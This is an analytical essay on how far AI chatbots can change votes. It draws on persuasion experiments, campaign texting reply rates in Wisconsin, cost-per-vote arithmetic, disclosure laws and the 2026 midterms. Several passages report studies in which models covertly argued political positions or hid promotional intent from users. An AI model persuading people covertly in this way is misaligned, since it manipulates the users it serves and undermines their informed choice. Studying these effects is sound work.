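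The researchers also placed people in the conversations and asked them minutes later how they would vote if the election were that day. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Studies of campaign contact suggest the effect would be smaller on election day. In Ohio, the effect of early canvassing disappeared, and in Kentucky, many people who intended to defect didn't vote that way. The American result is therefore compatible with the campaign ceiling. If the effect on stated votes fades as quickly as the effect on preferences, each model's effect would be under one percentage point after six weeks. Kalla and Broockman's large collection of experiments couldn't rule out an effect that small for personal contact.

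### Better than ads, and better at getting people to act

AI might still help campaigns if it works better than their current methods. In the 2025 comparison, real campaign ads did about as well as a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, repeated the test with newer models in two experiments with 19,145 people in total. The models raised the share of people supporting in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an ad. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but a technical fault had left the ad blank, so the researchers estimated its effect from their previous study.

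The models had more time to persuade than the ad did. A typical chat in the first experiment included 614 words from the model, while the ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds. Chen and colleagues also measured policy opinions immediately afterwards, and an advantage in changing those opinions may mean little for candidates. If a campaign ad hardly changes votes in a general election, something 50 percent more effective will hardly change them either, unless it gets around party loyalty or tells voters something new.

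Getting existing supporters to act may be more promising. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports experiments in which models asked UK adults to sign real petitions, which required giving a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a neutral chat, the conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Most of the increase in action came from people who already supported the cause, while most of the change in attitudes came from people who didn't. The prompt that emphasized facts was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

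This suggests a campaign might get more from AI by raising turnout than by converting opponents. Human canvassing shows a similar pattern. Working America's visits in North Carolina in 2016 raised turnout by nearly 2 points, and Kalla and Broockman think campaigns may spend too little on turnout. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes much less effort than voting, and neither the petition study nor Lin and colleagues checked whether participants voted. Mobilizing supporters is also a different goal from persuasion, which is what made deep canvassing famous.

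### If both sides use the same tools

Even if AI conversations move some votes, rival campaigns can buy similar models, so their efforts might cancel out. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the pro-Harris model raised her stated vote by 2.1 percentage points from before to after the chat, and the pro-Trump model raised his by 1.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. If both campaigns had reached equal numbers of similar voters, neither would have gained much.

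Exact cancellation is unlikely, though, because some messages are more persuasive than others. Hewitt, Coppock and colleagues (2024) analyzed 617 ads that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people, and found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness. A campaign that tests its prompts carefully could get a similar advantage. The choice of model matters too. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 gained 22.4 points on immigration and Grok 4 gained 18.8.

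A little-known candidate doesn't automatically give either side an advantage, even though voters have more to learn. Messages for and against Biden both worked in 2020, so both campaigns could have used voters' unfamiliarity with him. Unequal reach seems more likely to give one side an advantage. If only one campaign can get a voter to talk to its model, the other campaign can't use its own model to respond.

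## The case that reach is the limit

The trials of AI persuasion measured what happens once someone is talking to a model. A campaign first has to get the voter to talk, and some researchers think this matters more than how persuasive the model is. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* treats the total effect of a message as the number of people it reaches times its average effect on each of them. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but very persuasive messages are rarely that many times as persuasive as average ones, so the total usually depends mostly on reach.

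The results for AI fit this pattern. In the 2026 contest against canvassers and debaters, the AI's immediate effect was less than twice the humans'. That is a big lead by the standards of persuasion research, but a campaign would lose all of it if the AI reached half as many people as the humans would.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, 2026) expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if AI use becomes widespread, and expect durable changes in public opinion to remain difficult at scale. Simon (*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, 2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says it is harder to get someone's attention at all. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) adds that people in experiments have volunteered to read long, dense messages, which suggests they don't hold their views very strongly.

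The argument is that campaigns will run out of voters willing to talk long before they run out of computing power, even though AI lets a campaign that can't find more canvassers hold more conversations. Some of the best evidence comes from a small recruitment exercise in Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, and each conversation cost $3.68. Running the model accounted for about 5 cents of that, or about 1 percent.

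### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much a chatbot can persuade people when they choose the subject. The field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

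Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert persuasion had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

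This is good evidence that an assistant slipping political arguments into everyday use would change few minds. The reason is less clear. Users may rarely have brought up the policy, or the arguments may have been too subtle to work, and comparing the groups doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

A shopping experiment suggests that the subject of the conversation matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), people chose an e-book with help from a model that was promoting certain titles. The model's persuasion rate was 40.7 percent when it hid its intent and 55.5 percent when the titles carried a "Sponsored" label. Hidden promotion still worked fairly well, probably because every conversation was about choosing a book. People also have weaker views about an unfamiliar book than about economic policy.

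A campaign that contacts voters openly would have conversations like the open one in Kalla's experiment, which had a large effect. But the researchers assigned participants to that conversation, so the experiment doesn't show how many voters would agree to one if a campaign invited them, or whether those who agreed would be as easy to persuade.

### How many voters reply

The best-documented campaign use of AI conversation was in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election. The group Defend Our Courts hired Convos, a texting company, to contact voters it had identified as undecided and win support for the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000, or about 0.9 percent, responded.

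Getting someone to respond is much easier than getting them to have a conversation. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* uses the word "conversations" for what appear to be the same 10,000 responses. Neither report says how long the exchanges lasted, or whether the total includes people who only asked the sender to stop.

Other figures come from campaigns and from companies that sell the service. Tadepalli, citing CBS News, reports that 1.7 percent of targeted voters responded in one campaign. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political says that 5 to 10 percent of people reply. Both sources also give the share of repliers who continued the conversation, so we can estimate sustained take-up.

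| Source of the figure | Share who reply | Share of repliers who continue | Sustained take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin Public Radio | 0.9% | Not reported | Not reported |
| CBS News, cited by Tadepalli | 1.7% | 10–20%, for an hour or more | 0.2–0.3% |
| Vector Political, in NPR | 5–10% | 10–20%, for ten or more texts | 0.5–2% |

Ten texts is a more useful threshold than an hour of texting, because an hour may involve only a few minutes of attention and the median chat in Chen and colleagues' first experiment had about nine turns. By that measure, between one in 50 and one in 200 of the people Vector Political contacts have a conversation as long as the ones researchers have tested.

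Vector Political also reports sending 2.5 million texts and having 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. That is well below a reply rate of 5 to 10 percent, possibly because the firm counts only longer exchanges as conversations or texted the same people several times. A rate per text understates the share of people who ever reply when campaigns send each person several messages.

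Human canvassers have more conversations per attempt. In Miami, 27 percent of the people on the canvassers' list came to the door, though everyone on the list had already joined a survey. The rate was lower in the counts that the progressive Working Families Party gives in its *WFP Memo* (2025) on the previous year's Wisconsin court race. Its canvassers and callers had 25,605 one-on-one conversations, and the party counted 661,330 attempts in all. About 4 percent of attempts therefore led to a conversation, or more if the total includes other kinds of contact.

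A bot still saves considerable labor. In Kalla and Broockman's 2020 experiments, each canvasser talked with about 30 voters on average. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would take more than 330 canvassers. The Wisconsin bot had that many in less than three weeks. But the Working Families Party had more than twice as many using people.

The Wisconsin bot wasn't deep canvassing either. It introduced itself as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. Inviting voters to exchange personal stories, as deep canvassers do, might get more replies or fewer.

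### What a vote might cost

Take-up affects the cost per vote. Neither report on Wisconsin gives a cost, but if the campaign paid, say, 7 cents per voter for the texts and software, reaching 1.1 million people would cost $77,000, or $7.70 for each of the 10,000 conversations.

Assume also that 4 percent of those who talked changed their vote and that a third of the changes lasted until election day. The campaign would gain about 133 votes, at around $580 each. As a formula:

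cost per vote = cost per voter contacted ÷ (take-up × share who change × share of changes that last)

The 4 percent is a guess, probably a generous one, because it is higher than the shifts in stated votes that Lin and colleagues measured in the US presidential race. A less familiar race might allow larger shifts. The one third is close to the share of the effect that they found remained after about six weeks. The table shows the results under other assumptions, with the total cost held at $77,000.

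| Take-up | Change their vote | Changes that last | Votes gained | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 4% | One third | 133 | $580 |
| 1.7% | 4% | One third | 249 | $310 |
| 0.9% | 1% | One third | 33 | $2,310 |
| 0.9% | 4% | All | 400 | $190 |
| 1.7% | 10% | One third | 623 | $120 |

In all of these rows, a reply counts as a full conversation. If only the 10 to 20 percent of repliers who keep texting are open to persuasion, the cost in the first row rises to about $2,900 to $5,800 per vote.

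Chen and colleagues estimated much lower costs, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter. Their conversations were cheaper, at $2.39 to $3.68 each, but most of the difference comes from the size of the effect they assumed. They assumed five lasting changes per 100 conversations, compared with 1.3 under the Wisconsin assumptions. Those changes were also in opinion on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, which is easier to change than a vote.

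Chen and colleagues compared the chatbot with video ads, which they estimated cost $100 per persuaded voter, so the chatbot looks cheaper. This ranking depends on how much each method's effect shrinks outside an experiment. The researchers asked 12 experts how well the ads would work in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent of the experimental effect, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent, and left the chatbot's effect at full size. With the median answer, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers acknowledge that they may be overstating the chatbot's effect, since people on the survey platform engaged with it more than people who came from Meta.

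### Other ways to reach voters

Take-up might rise if campaigns found a better channel than texting. In NPR's report, Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texts worked until campaigns overused them. Cheap AI replies could make this overuse worse, because a campaign that can answer any number of voters would benefit from texting more of them, even though voters would then have more messages to ignore.

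Phone calls are closer to the original method, and AI can now make them. Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a study in which an AI phoned about 4,300 Americans and tried to change their political views. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive, and the results varied by topic and person. But the calls went to participants in an experiment, so the study is a poor guide to how many voters would stay on the line with an AI that called without warning.

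US law also restricts such calls. In 2024, after robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the primary, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial and prerecorded voices also cover AI-generated ones. Those limits generally require the consent of the person called. Wisconsin Public Radio describes the ruling as making AI-generated voice calls illegal, but a campaign could still call people who had agreed to it. Many of those people would already be supporters.

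Campaigns could also pay voters to talk. When Chen and colleagues added a $1 payment to their Meta ad, the cost of a conversation fell from $3.68 to $2.64. But 29 of the 102 people who started talking stopped after one statement. The 73 who made at least two statements were 0.9 percent of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, about the same as the response rate in Wisconsin. The researchers estimated that showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations. They thought even this might be too high, because a university ran the ads and university-sponsored surveys tend to get higher response rates. The survey platform was cheaper still, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States.

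Unions, churches and other groups that voters trust might get a better response by inviting their own members to talk to a chatbot. No published trial seems to have tested this. Members often share their group's politics, so the approach would probably help more with turnout than with persuading opponents. It could be more useful on issues where members disagree.

Another option is for a human canvasser to get the voter's attention and then hand over a phone or tablet running the AI. There is some precedent for this, since the Miami canvassers showed voters a video. Deep canvassing depends on skilled conversation, so leaving that part to the AI would let a campaign use volunteers with little training. But they would still have to do the hardest step themselves, which is walking to every house and knocking, including at the many where nobody answers.

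The chatbots people already use have the largest ready-made audience. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) cites surveys in which between 8 and 40 percent of US adults said they had used AI for election information, depending on how the survey asked. But campaigns don't control these chatbots, which rarely take sides openly. In the project's audit, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked it about the midterms from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a particular vote.

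In the audit, ChatGPT's answers also moved 0.10 standard deviations toward a user's party when it could draw on its memory of that user. The result is preliminary and the shift is small, but it would tend to reinforce people's views. A company could deliberately use its chatbot to persuade people. Those who ask it how to vote have raised the subject themselves, so covert persuasion might work better on them than on the users in Kalla's experiment.

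### Whether voters accept an AI canvasser

Even voters who notice an invitation may dislike it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom about campaign contact on issues they considered very important. They randomly varied whether the contact was meant to inform or persuade, and whether it came from a person or through AI. People judged the contact more harshly if it was meant to persuade or used AI. An AI deep canvasser would be judged more harshly on both counts. But the study measured opinions of campaign contact, and people may disapprove of a message and still reply to it.

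Hiding the AI's role would avoid some of this, but that is becoming harder to do legally. NPR reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, and that New Jersey may adopt a rule for AI-generated election information. KSL reports that 29 states ban political deepfakes or require labels on them, but these laws don't cover how a chatbot describes a candidate. First-message rules could affect take-up a lot, because voters usually decide whether to reply when they see that message.

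Texting companies disagree about the effect of disclosing that a texter is an AI. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, a vendor says that some people have longer conversations when they know they are talking to an AI, but this is an anecdote from someone selling the product. The chief executive of Peerly, a more traditional texting platform, told NPR that campaigns should disclose their bots immediately, but that a disclaimer defeats the purpose of personal texting.

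Among people who do start talking, knowing that the chatbot is an AI may matter less than knowing that it is meant to persuade them. Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no difference in Chen and colleagues' experiment. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment in the United Kingdom, found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar drop in persuasion when people think a model is politically biased, a perception that is hard to avoid for a bot that openly represents a campaign.

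*Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling participants an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory did not detectably weaken the AI's effect, and belief still fell by 9.1 points. But the estimated difference from the standard conversation ranged from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of 2.5, so disclosure could still have weakened the effect substantially. Disclosure probably reduces a campaign chatbot's effect somewhat without eliminating it.

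### The 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, the 2026 midterms should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. If the ads had been that persuasive, polls should have missed part of a late swing toward Republicans and underestimated them. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

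This is weak evidence about conversational AI. The money went to ads made with AI, which people watch like any other ad. Polls also miss for many reasons, such as misjudging who will turn out, and they would already have counted anyone the ads had persuaded earlier. Text conversations were a much smaller experiment. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that were still testing them in late October. One was that of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, where neither a win nor a loss would reveal much about his chatbot.

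Taylor's victory in Wisconsin earlier that year is no better evidence for the other side. She won by 20 points. According to America Votes, its coalition of 18 organizations in the state knocked on more than 90,000 doors, made over 220,000 calls, and sent more than a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. If the bot gained the few hundred votes that the more favorable assumptions allow, nobody could detect them in that result.
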